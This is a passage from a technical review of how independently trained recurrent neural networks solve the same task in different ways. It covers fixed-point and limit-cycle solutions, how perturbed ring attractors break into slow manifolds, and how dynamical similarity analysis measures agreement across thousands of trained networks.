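Turner and colleagues compared architectures on interval reproduction only. Some types of graph appeared in vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, though not equally often, while others appeared only in certain architectures. The most common type among the GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks, according to the text of the paper, though a figure caption describes it as rare. If 1% of vanilla solutions were of this type, a sample of 400 would contain none only about 2% of the time. So the type is very uncommon, if it occurs at all, in vanilla networks trained this way.

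Turner and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for all three architectures, so the nominal rate cannot explain the difference, although the same rate may suit one architecture better than another. It is also unclear whether vanilla networks cannot implement the type of solution common in GRUs or can but rarely learn it. One could test this by training a vanilla network to copy the responses of a GRU with that solution, including those outside the trained range.

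Two vanilla RNNs that differ only in their random seed can therefore time an interval in different ways, and a vanilla RNN and an LSTM can have the same graph. The architecture affects how likely each type is, but we cannot tell from the architecture alone which type a particular network has.

### How much freedom the output leaves

As a control, Turner and colleagues trained vanilla networks on the context-dependent integration task of the 2019 study. All formed an approximate line attractor. The researchers then gave the networks five unfamiliar input patterns that each summed to zero, and measured how far the final output was from zero. The errors varied considerably, even among networks with very low training error. Longer training reduced the variation but did not remove it.

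This variation was in degree rather than in kind. If an input of +1 lasts for 15 steps and an input of −1 for the next 15, an integrator with an eigenvalue of 0.999 ends at −0.2 and one with 0.99 ends at −2.0, because both leak but the second leaks faster. Turner and colleagues also measured several properties of each network's linearized dynamics, such as its second-largest eigenvalue, and found that these hardly correlated with one another or with the errors. Networks that share a line attractor can therefore differ in many independent ways. The control included no gated networks, so it did not test whether the many slow modes of gated networks would lead to larger differences in behaviour.

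Turner and colleagues say they do not know why some tasks allow several solutions and others do not. They conjecture that the 2019 tasks "require an informative output at all points in time", while theirs require one only at the end of the trial. This is plausible, because an integrating network has to output the running sum at every step, so any two states with different sums must differ along the readout direction. In interval reproduction, the correct output is 0 for 195 of the 200 steps. During those steps, the readout does not have to distinguish a long interval from a short one, and the state can take any path that leads to a Go pulse at the right time.

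However, the comparison that suggested the conjecture is weak evidence for it, because the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, the timing tasks require a network to measure time with no input to mark it, and the integration task does not. Continuous output also does not completely rule out other solutions. When Huang and colleagues moved a three-bit network through weight space, it lost its stable fixed points but continued to output all three bits.

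In one version of their delay task, Kurtkaya and colleagues also required the network to return its output to 0 after the response, and kept the rest of the task the same. The networks then learned limit cycles almost exclusively, even at short delays where slow points had been common. The likely reason is that a slow-point network tends to settle in a state that keeps the response on, whereas a cycle switches it off again. The stricter output therefore reduced the variety of solutions. Since the added zeros were the same on every trial and carried no information about the cue, this suggests that the variety of solutions depends on more than how informative the output is.

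In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four frequency bands in response to a brief pulse. Each network's continuous output was the average activity of all its units. The error depended only on how much of the output's power was in the requested band, so the network could produce any waveform with the right spectrum.

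The networks found two ways to switch from the alpha band (8–13 Hz) to the beta band (14–29 Hz). In 7 of them, the units stopped oscillating at alpha frequencies. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating at alpha frequencies, but at phases that cancelled in the average. In one of these 13 networks, the units' alpha oscillations were on average almost twice as large after the switch, even though alpha had vanished from the output. An error function that also scored the activity of single units would have ruled out the solution based on cancellation.

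Some features were more consistent. In all but a few of the 20 networks, the units most active in the slowest rhythm were largely different from those most active in the others. Because other features varied so much, Yamaguti and Nakamura warn against drawing conclusions about a mechanism from a single training run. The warning also applies to part of their own analysis, because they reported a fixed-point analysis for only one network. In that network, they found that a shift in the units' average activity moved the state from near one unstable fixed point to near another, with linearized frequencies of 27.7 and 34.4 Hz, and that this switched the rhythm from beta to gamma (30–50 Hz).

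## Remembering a continuous value: different fixed points on a shared slow manifold

An animal that tracks which way it is facing has to remember an angle, which can take any value on a circle. The usual theoretical model for such a memory is a continuous attractor, a line or ring of fixed points that attracts nearby states, so the network can hold any value. The line attractors of integrating networks approximate a continuous attractor. But almost any change in the weights destroys an exact continuous attractor, and two networks that remember an angle equally well can have very different fixed points.

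### How a line or ring of fixed points breaks

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two ReLU units that inhibit each other:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + \max(0,\ 1 - x_2), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + \max(0,\ 1 - x_1)$$

The dots denote rates of change. In continuous time an eigenvalue is a rate of growth, so an eigenvalue of 0 here corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 for an update rule. Every state with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and neither unit below 0 is a fixed point. The eigenvalue is 0 along this line and −2 across it, so a state pushed off the line returns quickly, while a state pushed along it stays at its new position.

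If each unit inhibits itself with a weight of −0.01, the difference between the two units shrinks by 1% per unit of time, and the only fixed point left is the one where they are equal. With a weight of +0.01, the difference grows until one unit's activity reaches zero. This leaves an attractor at each end of the line and a saddle in the middle. For random changes to all four weights, Ságodi and colleagues calculated a probability of 3/4 for a single fixed point and 1/4 for three, so the probability that the line survives is zero.

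A ring breaks in much the same way. Suppose the stored angle $\theta$ moves according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \varepsilon \sin(k\theta)$$

where $k$ is a whole number. If $\varepsilon = 0$, nothing moves and every angle is a fixed point. For any other $\varepsilon$, only the angles where the sine is 0 remain fixed. These are the $2k$ multiples of $\pi/k$ between 0 and $2\pi$. The slope alternates between $+k\varepsilon$ and $-k\varepsilon$ from one to the next, so stable and unstable points take turns around the ring. With $k = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, there are attractors at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller makes the drift a hundred times slower but leaves the same six fixed points.

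If we add a constant larger than $\varepsilon$ to the right-hand side, the rate never reaches 0, so the ring has no fixed points and the state travels around it on a limit cycle. A perturbed ring has either alternating stable and unstable fixed points or a limit cycle, except in borderline cases where a stable and an unstable point merge.

Ságodi and colleagues found this pattern in several models from neuroscience. When they added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights of a six-neuron model of a fly's sense of direction, the ring collapsed to between 2 and 12 fixed points. The number stayed the same over a range of perturbation sizes, as it does in the sine example. Other models have no exact ring even before their weights are perturbed. In one, a bump of activity moves around a circle of $N$ neurons, and there are $N$ stable fixed points. Another would have an exact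 ring only with infinitely many neurons.

### Why the ring itself survives

Suppose the angle stays constant and the radius $r$ changes at the rate $-2(r-1)$, so that every point on the ring of radius 1 is a fixed point and nearby states return to the ring. Adding a constant 0.01 to the rates of both the radius and the angle makes the radius settle at 1.005 instead. Nothing pulls the angle back, so it keeps changing and goes around the whole circle in about 628 time units. This small change moves the ring outwards by half a percent and destroys every fixed point on it. If the added term varied with the angle, the radius at which states settle would vary too, so the ring would be slightly dented, but it would still be a closed curve that attracts nearby states.

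This argument treats the angle as constant while the radius settles, which is nearly true if settling is much faster than drifting. Fenichel's theorem makes the argument rigorous for smooth dynamics and a bounded continuous attractor with eigenvalues clearly below 0 in every direction across it. After a small enough perturbation, there is still a curve or surface of the same kind, called a slow manifold, at a distance at most proportional to the size of the perturbation. It still attracts nearby states, and a state that starts on it stays on it, except possibly at the ends of a line. The theorem does not give a threshold for the perturbation's size, so one has to check whether a trained network has a gap between fast and slow directions.

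Ságodi and colleagues also proved a converse, that if the fastest drift on a slow manifold has speed $\eta$, a change to the dynamics no larger than $\eta$ can cancel the drift and restore an exact continuous attractor. The maximum drift speed therefore measures how far the network is from having such an attractor. But the change that cancels the drift can be any function of the state, so it might not be achievable by adjusting the network's weights.

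### Networks trained to remember an angle

To see whether training leads to such slow manifolds, Ságodi and colleagues used two tasks:

- **Angular velocity integration:** the network starts from a given angle, receives a smoothly varying angular velocity for 256 steps, and has to report the sine and cosine of the current angle.
- **Memory-guided saccade:** the network sees a target on a circle, waits 50 to 400 steps for a cue, and then has to report where the target was. (A saccade is a rapid eye movement.)

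The trained networks were LSTMs, GRUs and vanilla RNNs with tanh, ReLU or rectified tanh units. There were ten networks of each kind at each of three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units), but the LSTMs had half as many units to match the number of parameters. Random noise disturbed the hidden state throughout training. Some networks failed to learn, so the analysis of errors covered only those with a normalised squared error below 0.01.

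To find the slow manifold, they ran each trained network for 16 times the length of the task and kept the parts of each trajectory slower than a thousandth of its top speed. They fitted a closed curve to these states and looked for places where the direction of movement along it reversed. Such a place is a stable fixed point if the states on both sides move towards it and a saddle if they move away.

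Most networks had a ring of alternating stable points and saddles, but the number and spacing of these points varied a lot between networks. Less commonly, networks stored an angle as a small, continuing oscillation. Their slow manifold was the surface of a doughnut, with a few stable limit cycles at different positions around it. The LSTMs and GRUs also had slow rings with varying numbers of fixed points. Networks that integrated two angular velocities at once had a doughnut-shaped slow manifold, as expected for two independent angles.

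The drift speed limits the error during a trial. A state that moves at a speed of at most $\eta$ cannot be further than $\eta t$ from its starting point after a time $t$. Over the 256 steps of the integration task, the trained networks' errors stayed within this bound. After much longer times the fixed points matter more, because every stored angle ends up at one of the attractors. The sine example shows both effects. In each row of this table, the maximum speed is 0.001 radians per time unit, which limits the error after 100 units to 5.7 degrees:

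| Movement along the ring | Attractors | Average error after 100 units | Average error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 \sin(3\theta)$ | 3 points | 3.6° | 30° |
| $0.001 \sin(12\theta)$ | 12 points | 3.4° | 7.5° |
| constant, 0.001 | 1 limit cycle | 5.7° | 90° |

The first two rings would perform almost equally well on a test lasting 100 time units, although the second has four times as many attractors and a quarter of the long-run error. The limit cycle eventually does no better than guessing, unless the readout can correct for elapsed time. In the trained networks, too, the long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, and networks with similar errors at 256 steps could differ greatly later on. Ságodi and colleagues also measured how much information about the angle eventually remains. If equally large regions lead to each attractor, the first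 ring retains $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits and the second $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits.

Ságodi and colleagues write that "all solutions involve a slow manifold", but in their limitations they say only that the results indicate a slow ring in most solutions, because they described the manifolds explicitly for a representative set. Their method also favours finding a ring, because it selects the slow states whose readouts lie closest to the target circle and then fits a closed curve to them. The gap in the eigenvalues is better evidence. In the two example networks for which they show it, the largest eigenvalue stays near 0 along the ring, well separated from the next one. Long simulations also ended at the stable points the method had identified.

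Training with noise and a linear readout probably makes slow manifolds more likely. The noise penalises solutions that cannot correct small disturbances, and the linear readout makes it hard to store an angle in the phase of a fast oscillation. A chain of units that passes its inputs along, like the one that can solve the integration task of the 2019 study, does not meet the conditions under which Ságodi and colleagues expect a slow manifold. The result therefore applies to noise-trained networks with linear readouts, whichever of these architectures they have.

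### Fixed points as the variable property

In the 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the geometry of the activity varied with the architecture while the fixed points mostly matched. For the memory of an angle, fixed-point topology varies even among networks with the same architecture. In the rings with 3 and 12 point attractors, for example, the states stay within a few degrees of each other for the first 100 time units, so they would look nearly identical under SVCCA. The eigenvalues along the rings lie within ±0.003 and ±0.012, which makes little difference in a trial of that length. But the first ring has 6 fixed points and the second has 24, so the 2019 procedure could not have compared their graphs and would have discarded at least one of them.

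The likely reason is that fixed-point topology describes where states end up after unlimited time, while the training error is measured over only a few hundred steps. In the three-bit memory task, the attractors restore a memory within a trial after noise or a weak pulse. On a slow ring, however, the state may cover only a small part of the distance to the nearest attractor before the trial ends. Moving that attractor by 20 degrees would barely change the error, so training has little effect on the number or position of the attractors.

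The contrast also depends on what counts as a fixed point. If we accept any state that moves by less than 0.01 per time unit, every state on both rings qualifies, and both networks have a ring attractor. The 2019 study treated slow points as fixed points in this way and found approximate line attractors in every architecture, so its integration result agrees with the finding of Ságodi and colleagues. The networks look different only when a search is precise enough to separate the true fixed points from the slow points between them.

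The networks here all have a closed, attracting curve with slow movement along it. This is a weaker similarity than a common representational geometry, because the ring can be a flat circle in one network and bend through many dimensions in another. Ságodi and colleagues did not measure how closely the hidden states of different architectures match after a linear alignment, so the differences measured with SVCCA in 2019 may well exist in these networks too.

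### What two GRU units can do

One could suspect that the fixed points vary because some architectures cannot produce a ring of them. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, investigated this for very small GRUs. Their continuous-time version of the GRU follows

$$\dot{h} = (1-u)\cdot(c - h)$$

with the update gate $u$ and the candidate state $c$ as before. As in the gated one-bit unit of the first section, the update gate changes only the speed of movement and leaves the fixed points where they are. When it is close to 1 the state barely moves, so the network can hold a memory where it has no fixed point.

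Jordan and colleagues proved that a single unit always has one, two or three fixed points. For two units, Jordan, Sokół and Park's 2019 preprint of the same title lists 36 arrangements with more than one fixed point, found by hand. The largest has 11 fixed points, of which five are attractors, five are saddles and one is unstable in both directions. Without the reset gate, two units can have at most four attractors. Even with two units, the count can depend on numerical precision. According to the published version, a kind of fixed point that the preprint had counted as one is really a cluster of four, too close together for the computer's arithmetic to separate.

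Changing one parameter can also change the arrangement completely. Jordan and colleagues set the recurrent weights of two units to 3 times a rotation by an angle $\alpha$ and fixed the reset gates at one half. At $\alpha = 60^\circ$ the network has a single stable fixed point. At about $48^\circ$ this point becomes unstable and a limit cycle forms around it. As $\alpha$ decreases further, the cycle slows until eight new fixed points appear and the network becomes a two-bit memory with nine fixed points, like the pair of one-bit units in the first section.

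Jordan and colleagues found no continuous attractor in any of their analyses. The closest thing they found was a "pseudo-line attractor", a short stretch of very slow movement around a single fixed point. They then trained two-unit GRUs to predict 29 steps of data from systems with known dynamics. The networks learned a limit cycle and approximated a line attractor over short intervals, but they failed to learn a ring attractor and had a few isolated fixed points instead. Networks with 4, 8 and 16 units approximated the ring progressively better. Jordan and colleagues concluded that GRUs cannot learn continuous attractors, "seemingly in any finite dimension".

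The proof covers only one unit, so for larger networks this is a conjecture based on a few experiments. Even if true, it would matter less than it seems to, because in practice a ReLU network should also end up with an approximate line attractor, as a GRU does. The pair of ReLU units at the start of this section has an exact line attractor, so some vanilla networks can represent one, but gradient descent would have to set several weights to exactly the right values and keep them there.

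### Training conditions that favour slow points or cycles

The delay tasks of Kurtkaya and colleagues also involve a continuous quantity, the time since a cue. In networks trained on these tasks, long delays, high learning rates and a required silence after the response favoured limit cycles over slow points.

The simplified models behind their scaling laws explain the effect of the delay. The slow-point model has one state variable and one trainable number $r$:

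$$\dot{x} = x^2 + r$$

Starting from 0, $x$ moves slowly through the slow region and then rises sharply at time $\pi/(2\sqrt{r})$, which switches the output on. Responding after a delay $T$ therefore requires $r = \pi^2/(4T^2)$. If the response should also last $T$ and $r$ falls to a quarter of this value, the output switches on only when the trial is over. Small changes in $r$ no longer affect the error, so the gradient is zero and learning stops.

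A single training step is dangerous if it can carry $r$ from the correct value into this dead zone. The distance is $3\pi^2/(16T^2)$ and the slope of the error at the correct value is $2T^2/\pi^2$, so the highest safe learning rate is the first divided by the second:

$$\alpha_{\text{slow}} = \frac{3\pi^4}{32}\,T^{-4} \approx 9.1\,T^{-4}$$

In the limit-cycle model, the output switches on after half a turn, so the trainable number is the frequency, which should be $1/(2T)$. The dead zone is $1/(4T)$ away and the slope is $6T$, which gives

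$$\alpha_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{1}{24}\,T^{-2} \approx 0.042\,T^{-2}$$

At a delay of 10 time units, the highest usable learning rate is about twice as high for the slow-point model as for the cycle model. At a delay of 30, it is four times as high for the cycle model as for the slow-point model. The two limits cross near a delay of 15. Trained networks show the same kind of crossover, though we should not expect it at exactly this delay because they have many more parameters.

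In the trained networks, the highest workable learning rate fell roughly as $T^{-2.4}$ in the original task and $T^{-1.6}$ when the network also had to return to silence. The first exponent is in the range the theory predicts for limit cycles, but the second is outside it. Kurtkaya and colleagues also trained 8,000 networks on a version without a delay. Response length had little effect on whether these networks learned, so most of the difficulty in the original task comes from remembering across the delay.

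The mechanism can even change during a single training run. In one network, Kurtkaya and colleagues saw a line of slow points form, bend into a curve and finally give way to a limit cycle. If they had stopped training early, they would have classified the network differently.

Input noise may also matter. In their preprint, Jordan and colleagues trained a two-unit GRU to remember whether three 1s or three −1s came before seven random numbers. When the random numbers had a variance of 1, the network stored the answer in two stable fixed points. With a variance of 2.5, it used a limit cycle, which should fail on longer sequences because the answer depends on where the state is along the cycle at the end. They describe only one trained network for each noise level, so the difference could be due to chance.

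Slow points and limit cycles can also occur together. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes a network whose activity slows near several slow points during the delay, long enough to preserve the memory, and converges to a limit cycle only much later. Kurtkaya and colleagues classified their successful networks by whether the activity was still varying after the trial. By that rule, this network would probably count as a limit-cycle network, even though slow points help hold its memory during the delay.

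## What makes independently trained networks agree: an experiment with 3,400 networks

Vanilla networks can learn slow points or limit cycles on the same task, depending on the delay, the learning rate and the random seed. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked which training conditions make networks from different seeds more alike. (This is a separate study from the one in which Huang, Ostrow and colleagues moved a three-bit network through weight space.) They trained 3,400 vanilla tanh networks, usually with 128 units, using 50 seeds for each of 68 conditions.

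Two of the four tasks, flip-flop memory and sine wave generation, also appeared in the 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. The third is delayed discrimination, in which the network compares the heights of two pulses. In the fourth, path integration, the network receives a heading and a speed at every step and must report its position in a bounded arena. The researchers varied task difficulty, the strength of feature learning (how far training reshapes the network's initial random activity), the number of units, and regularization.

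To make sure the networks had learned each task about equally well, Huang and colleagues stopped training three epochs after the error reached a threshold fixed for each task. Within each condition, the standard deviation of the final errors was 1% to 18% of their mean. The sine wave networks varied the most, but the differences were small in absolute terms because their final error averaged only 0.32% of their initial error.

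### Three measures of disagreement

The study uses the term "solution degeneracy" for variation among networks that perform a task equally well, and measures it separately in behaviour, dynamics and weights.

To measure how much the networks differed in behaviour, the researchers tested them on trials twice as long as in training (or with twice the delay, for delayed discrimination) and took the standard deviation of their errors. This measure is rather crude. If one network's output drifts up and another's drifts down by the same amount, both have the same error, so the measure misses the difference. Errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 also have ten times the standard deviation of errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so anything that improves all the networks also makes them look more consistent.

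For weights, they used the distance between two recurrent matrices after the best reordering of the units:

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_{P}\, \lVert W_1 - P^{\top} W_2 P \rVert_F$$

Here $P$ is a permutation that reorders the units. The reordering is necessary because the units are numbered arbitrarily, so swapping two of them changes the matrix but not the network. With 128 units there are about $4 \times 10^{215}$ orderings, so no search can try them all. But when the researchers shuffled a network's units and compared it with the original, the search correctly returned a distance of 0.

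For dynamics, they averaged the distance from dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) over all pairs of networks.

### What a DSA distance measures

Ostrow and colleagues introduced DSA in *Beyond Geometry* to compare the rules by which two networks' activity changes, not the shapes it traces out. In the version used here, it works as follows:

1. Record a network's hidden states and keep the principal components that hold 99% of the variance.
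2. Join each state to a number of earlier states to form a longer vector.
3. Find the matrix $A$ that best predicts each of these vectors from the one before it.
4. Do the same for the second network to get $B$, and compute

$$d_{\text{DSA}}(A, B) = \min_{C}\, \lVert A - C B C^{-1} \rVert_F$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection. The earlier states help when the current one is not enough to predict the next. If we record only the height of a sine wave that advances by 10.8 degrees per step, a height of 0.5 leaves open whether the wave is rising or falling. Two successive heights settle it, and the next is then $1.965\,x_t - x_{t-1}$. With enough earlier states, a linear rule can also approximate many nonlinear systems.

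SVCCA, by contrast, treats every time step as a separate sample. Shuffling the time steps of both networks in the same way leaves the SVCCA score unchanged but would make $A$ and $B$ meaningless.

DSA can give a nonzero distance between two systems with the same topological structure. Suppose each system has a single variable, which is multiplied at each step by 0.9 in one system and by 0.5 in the other. In one dimension $C$ can only be 1 or −1, which cancels out, so the DSA distance is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. Both systems have one stable fixed point at 0 and nothing else. They are also topologically conjugate, because raising the size of every state to the power 6.58 and keeping its sign turns a decay by 0.9 into a decay by 0.5. Huang and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that DSA "compares the topological structure of the neural dynamics", and *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks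 optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) gives much the same mistaken reason for using it.

The distance between the system with factor 0.9 and one with factor 1.1 is only 0.2, although their topologies differ because the fixed point is stable in the first and unstable in the second. This is half the distance between the two systems with the same topology.

DSA distances also depend on geometry. The two-unit integrator from the section on context-dependent integration had the matrix on the left below. The matrix on the right describes the same system in slanted coordinates:

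$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two would be identical under SVCCA, because a linear map turns one into the other. Their DSA distance is 0.38, because a rotation alone cannot undo the slant.

Godara and colleagues found the same problem in the full procedure. They started from systems in which the distance to a fixed point shrinks by a factor of 0.5 or 0.8 per step, relabelled the states with a smooth, wavy function, and compared each system with its relabelled version. A measure of topology should give 0 every time. The DSA distance, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling became stronger. Their own alternative, which allows only alignments that come from a relabelling of states, stayed below about 0.08. It had an advantage over DSA because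 they gave it the right family of relabellings to search, but that does not change the result for DSA.

They also proved that even a distance of 0 would not guarantee the same topology. They constructed two systems whose exact, infinite-dimensional operators match after the equivalent of a rotation, although one has $2 \cdot 2^n$ states that recur after $n$ steps and the other has $2 \cdot 3^n$.

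DSA is better described as a comparison of how fast activity decays, grows and rotates, though geometry also affects it, so it is closer to comparing linearized dynamics than fixed-point topology. It can still be useful. In *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a task made up of several simpler ones. They expected networks that had practised all the simpler tasks to be more similar to directly trained networks than those that had practised only some or had no training. DSA distances showed this order, but CKA and a measure based on rotating one set of states onto another did not. Pairs of networks that differed more in accuracy also had larger DSA distances, though the relationship accounted for only 12% of the variance.

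### What made the networks more alike

| Change | Dynamics (DSA) | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| More units | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Huang and colleagues show the sizes of these changes in plots and summarise them in the text only as directions. They do give numbers for a useful baseline, the DSA distance between two halves of the same network's trials. Distances between networks were on average about ten times larger than this baseline, so the networks from different seeds really did differ. But the baseline itself fell as the tasks got harder. These are its 95% confidence intervals:

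| Task | Easiest version | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop memory | 0.011–0.013 | 0.006–0.009 |
| Delayed discrimination | 0.039–0.064 | 0.025–0.032 |
| Sine wave generation | 0.057–0.102 | 0.048–0.073 |
| Path integration | 0.023–0.037 | 0.010–0.018 |

Both halves come from one network, so the true distance is 0 at every level of difficulty. But the measured distance fell by between a quarter and a half as the task got harder, going by the midpoints. DSA must therefore be affected by something besides differences in dynamics, perhaps how well a linear rule fits the activity. If the distances between networks fell by a similar fraction, that fall would be weak evidence that harder tasks make networks agree. Dividing each distance by its baseline would have made the comparison cleaner.

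An average distance also cannot show whether all the networks moved closer together. Suppose 50 networks split evenly between two types, with a distance of 1 between types and 0 within each. The average over all pairs is 0.51. If the split changes to 45 and 5, the average falls to 0.18, although the two types are as different as before. This matters for delayed discrimination because Turner and colleagues had found some networks that store the first pulse in fixed points and others that store it in limit cycles.

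To control the strength of feature learning, the researchers divided the network's output by a number $\gamma$ and adjusted the learning rate to match. With a small $\gamma$, a network can solve the task with the random activity it had at the start, which is called "lazy" learning. With a large $\gamma$, its readout has to produce a bigger signal for the same output, and training changes the weights and the activity more. Harder tasks also moved the weights further from their starting values, even when $\gamma$ stayed the same.

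Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike but their errors on longer trials more varied. The average error on those trials also rose on three of the four tasks, which Huang and colleagues suspect is due to overfitting. DSA compared activity only from the training trials, so low DSA distances do not guarantee similar behaviour on longer ones. Networks that match closely during a trial can diverge afterwards, like the rings with 3 and 12 attractors in the previous section.

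Adding units usually makes a network learn more lazily, so when the researchers varied network size, they scaled the weights and learning rates to hold feature learning roughly constant. Without this scaling, larger vanilla RNNs still had more similar dynamics on most tasks. On three-bit memory, however, the widest networks learned lazily and their dynamics became less alike, so adding units alone does not always make networks more consistent.

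The average SVCCA distance did not follow the pattern in the table, and changed in no consistent direction as the researchers varied the same four factors. They consider this unsurprising, and it fits the 2019 study's separation between geometry and dynamics. But it also means that harder tasks make networks agree on only one of these two measures of their activity.

### Why the weights moved apart

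In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a shorter account for a wider audience, Huang and Rajan (2026) offer two explanations for why the weights diverge. One is that solutions to a harder task occupy thinner slices of a higher-dimensional space and so lie further apart. The other is that harder tasks move the weights further from their random starting values. Simple geometry shows how this second effect would separate networks. If two networks start a distance of 1 apart and each moves a distance $m$ in an unrelated direction, they end up $\sqrt{1 + 2m^2}$ apart, which is 1.22 for $m = 0.5$ and 1.73 for $m = 1$.

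Some of the other weight results may be partly built into the measure. Halving every weight in two networks halves the distance between them, so a penalty that shrinks the weights will tend to make the networks look more alike. For networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divided the distance by the number of recurrent weights, which is $n^2$ for $n$ units. Random weights typically have a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the distance between two random matrices is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ and the normalised distance to $n^{-3/2}$. Two untrained networks with 256 units would then be eight times closer than two with 64. (If the researchers compared the weights before applying their scaling for network size, the factor would be two.) An untrained baseline at each size would be needed to show that training contributed to the result.

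Weight distances may also reveal little about computation. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, removed parts of trained recurrent matrices and measured the effect on the output. Dräger first rotated each matrix into Schur form, which has the eigenvalues on the diagonal (complex pairs take up small blocks) and the one-way couplings between modes above it. The left-hand matrix of the two-unit integrator above already has this form, with a coupling of 0.5. Setting the coupling to 0 preserves both eigenvalues, but an input that pushes the state to (0.5, 0.5) now leaves 0.5 in memory instead of 1.

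Dräger called modes "leading" if their eigenvalues were at least 90% as large as the largest one, and then removed couplings in groups without retraining. The table gives the errors as fractions of the target's variance, so a constant output at the target's mean would score 1:

| Task | Error before | Added error without couplings among the other modes | Added error without couplings from the others into the leading modes |
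|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Sine wave generation | 0.004 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

The networks mostly kept the three-bit memory but not the sine waves. In a fourth task, networks had to replay a sequence. One network kept its perfect accuracy without the couplings among the other modes, but fell to about 64% without the couplings into the leading modes, compared with 50% for guessing. A second network had almost no such couplings to begin with, and its accuracy did not drop in either case.

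Dräger concludes that raw weight distance can mislead, because large changes can preserve a network's function and small ones can destroy it. The evidence comes only from vanilla networks, with three seeds for each task in the table, and a harmless removal may have affected only directions that the activity never used. Even with these limits, being "less alike in weights" is a poor guide to whether two networks compute differently.

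### The contravariance principle

Huang and colleagues present their results as empirical support for the contravariance principle. Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed this principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* to explain why networks trained to recognise objects resemble the primate visual system, even without being fitted to neural data. They call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A then has no more solutions than B, so two networks that solve A are more likely to be alike in the ways that matter for the task. For example, far fewer networks can sort photographs into 1,000 categories than can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background.

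The step about the number of solutions follows from logic, and it applies to the flip-flop task because a network that stores three bits also stores two if we ignore the third channel. But fewer solutions aren't necessarily more similar. Imagine that an easy task has five solutions, at positions −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1 on a line. Their average distance from each other is 0.8. If a harder task rules out the three in the middle, the remaining two are 2 apart. Whether difficulty brings solutions closer together depends on which ones it eliminates, and we need an experiment to find that out.

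In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, dynamics and behaviour changed in the predicted direction, but weights changed in the opposite direction. In a figure caption, Cao and Yamins describe the spread of solutions as the size and variability of the set of possible parameter settings, so by that definition the change in weights is evidence against the principle. Their main text expects similarity only in "functionally relevant ways", in which case the weights would not count against it. But unless someone specifies the relevant properties in advance, a defender of the principle could dismiss any property that fails to converge as irrelevant.

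Training also does not sample evenly from all possible solutions. Harder tasks brought stronger feature learning, and stronger feature learning made the dynamics more alike even when the task stayed the same. The networks could therefore agree because of how they learned, not because few solutions exist. Simplicity bias, the tendency of trained recurrent networks to use few, low-dimensional structures, could have a similar effect. One could separate these explanations by making the task harder while adjusting $\gamma$ to keep feature learning constant, as the researchers did when they varied network size.

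Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since proved a version of the principle for layered networks with ReLU units or a smooth variant of them. If a linear map relates the activity of two networks in two successive layers, units in the first of these layers must match one to one, up to scaling, wherever the task uses their nonlinearity. If the task needs the nonlinearity of at least $m$ of the layer's $d$ units, the matching fraction is at least $m/d$, or 75% when the task needs 96 of 128 units.

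The theorem gives a strong bound only when a network has few units beyond those the task requires. Three tanh units can store three bits, so the bound for a 128-unit network on that task would be about 2%, even if the theorem extended to recurrent tanh networks. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the finding that weights diverged.

### Asking for a second output

Besides adding channels, Huang and colleagues made delayed discrimination harder by lengthening the delay and, in a separate experiment, by requiring the network to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as which pulse was higher. Both changes made the networks' dynamics and their errors on longer trials more alike, but their weights less alike. The second output also gave the networks additional line attractors, presumably because they had to hold a continuous difference.

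Because most of the task stayed the same, this is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated tasks, such as the one that led Turner and colleagues to their conjecture about informative output. It supports the idea that requiring more output narrows the range of solutions. However, as the researchers acknowledge, the second output changed both the number of outputs and how much the network had to remember. A second output that repeated the first would have separated the effects of these two changes.

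Part of the effect may also follow automatically from the linear readout. Every network that outputs the difference must encode it along some direction of its hidden state, with nearly the same time course. The new output therefore adds a shared component to the activity of all the networks, which could lower the average DSA distance even if the rest of their activity stayed just as varied. Removing the readout directions before running DSA would show whether the rest had converged too.

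### DSA across architectures

Nearly all the networks in this study were vanilla RNNs. In a supplementary experiment, Huang and colleagues trained GRUs on sine waves and again found that as the number of channels increased, the networks' dynamics became more alike and their weights less alike. This suggests that the effect of difficulty is not limited to vanilla networks, but we can't infer from it how different a GRU is from a vanilla network on the same task.

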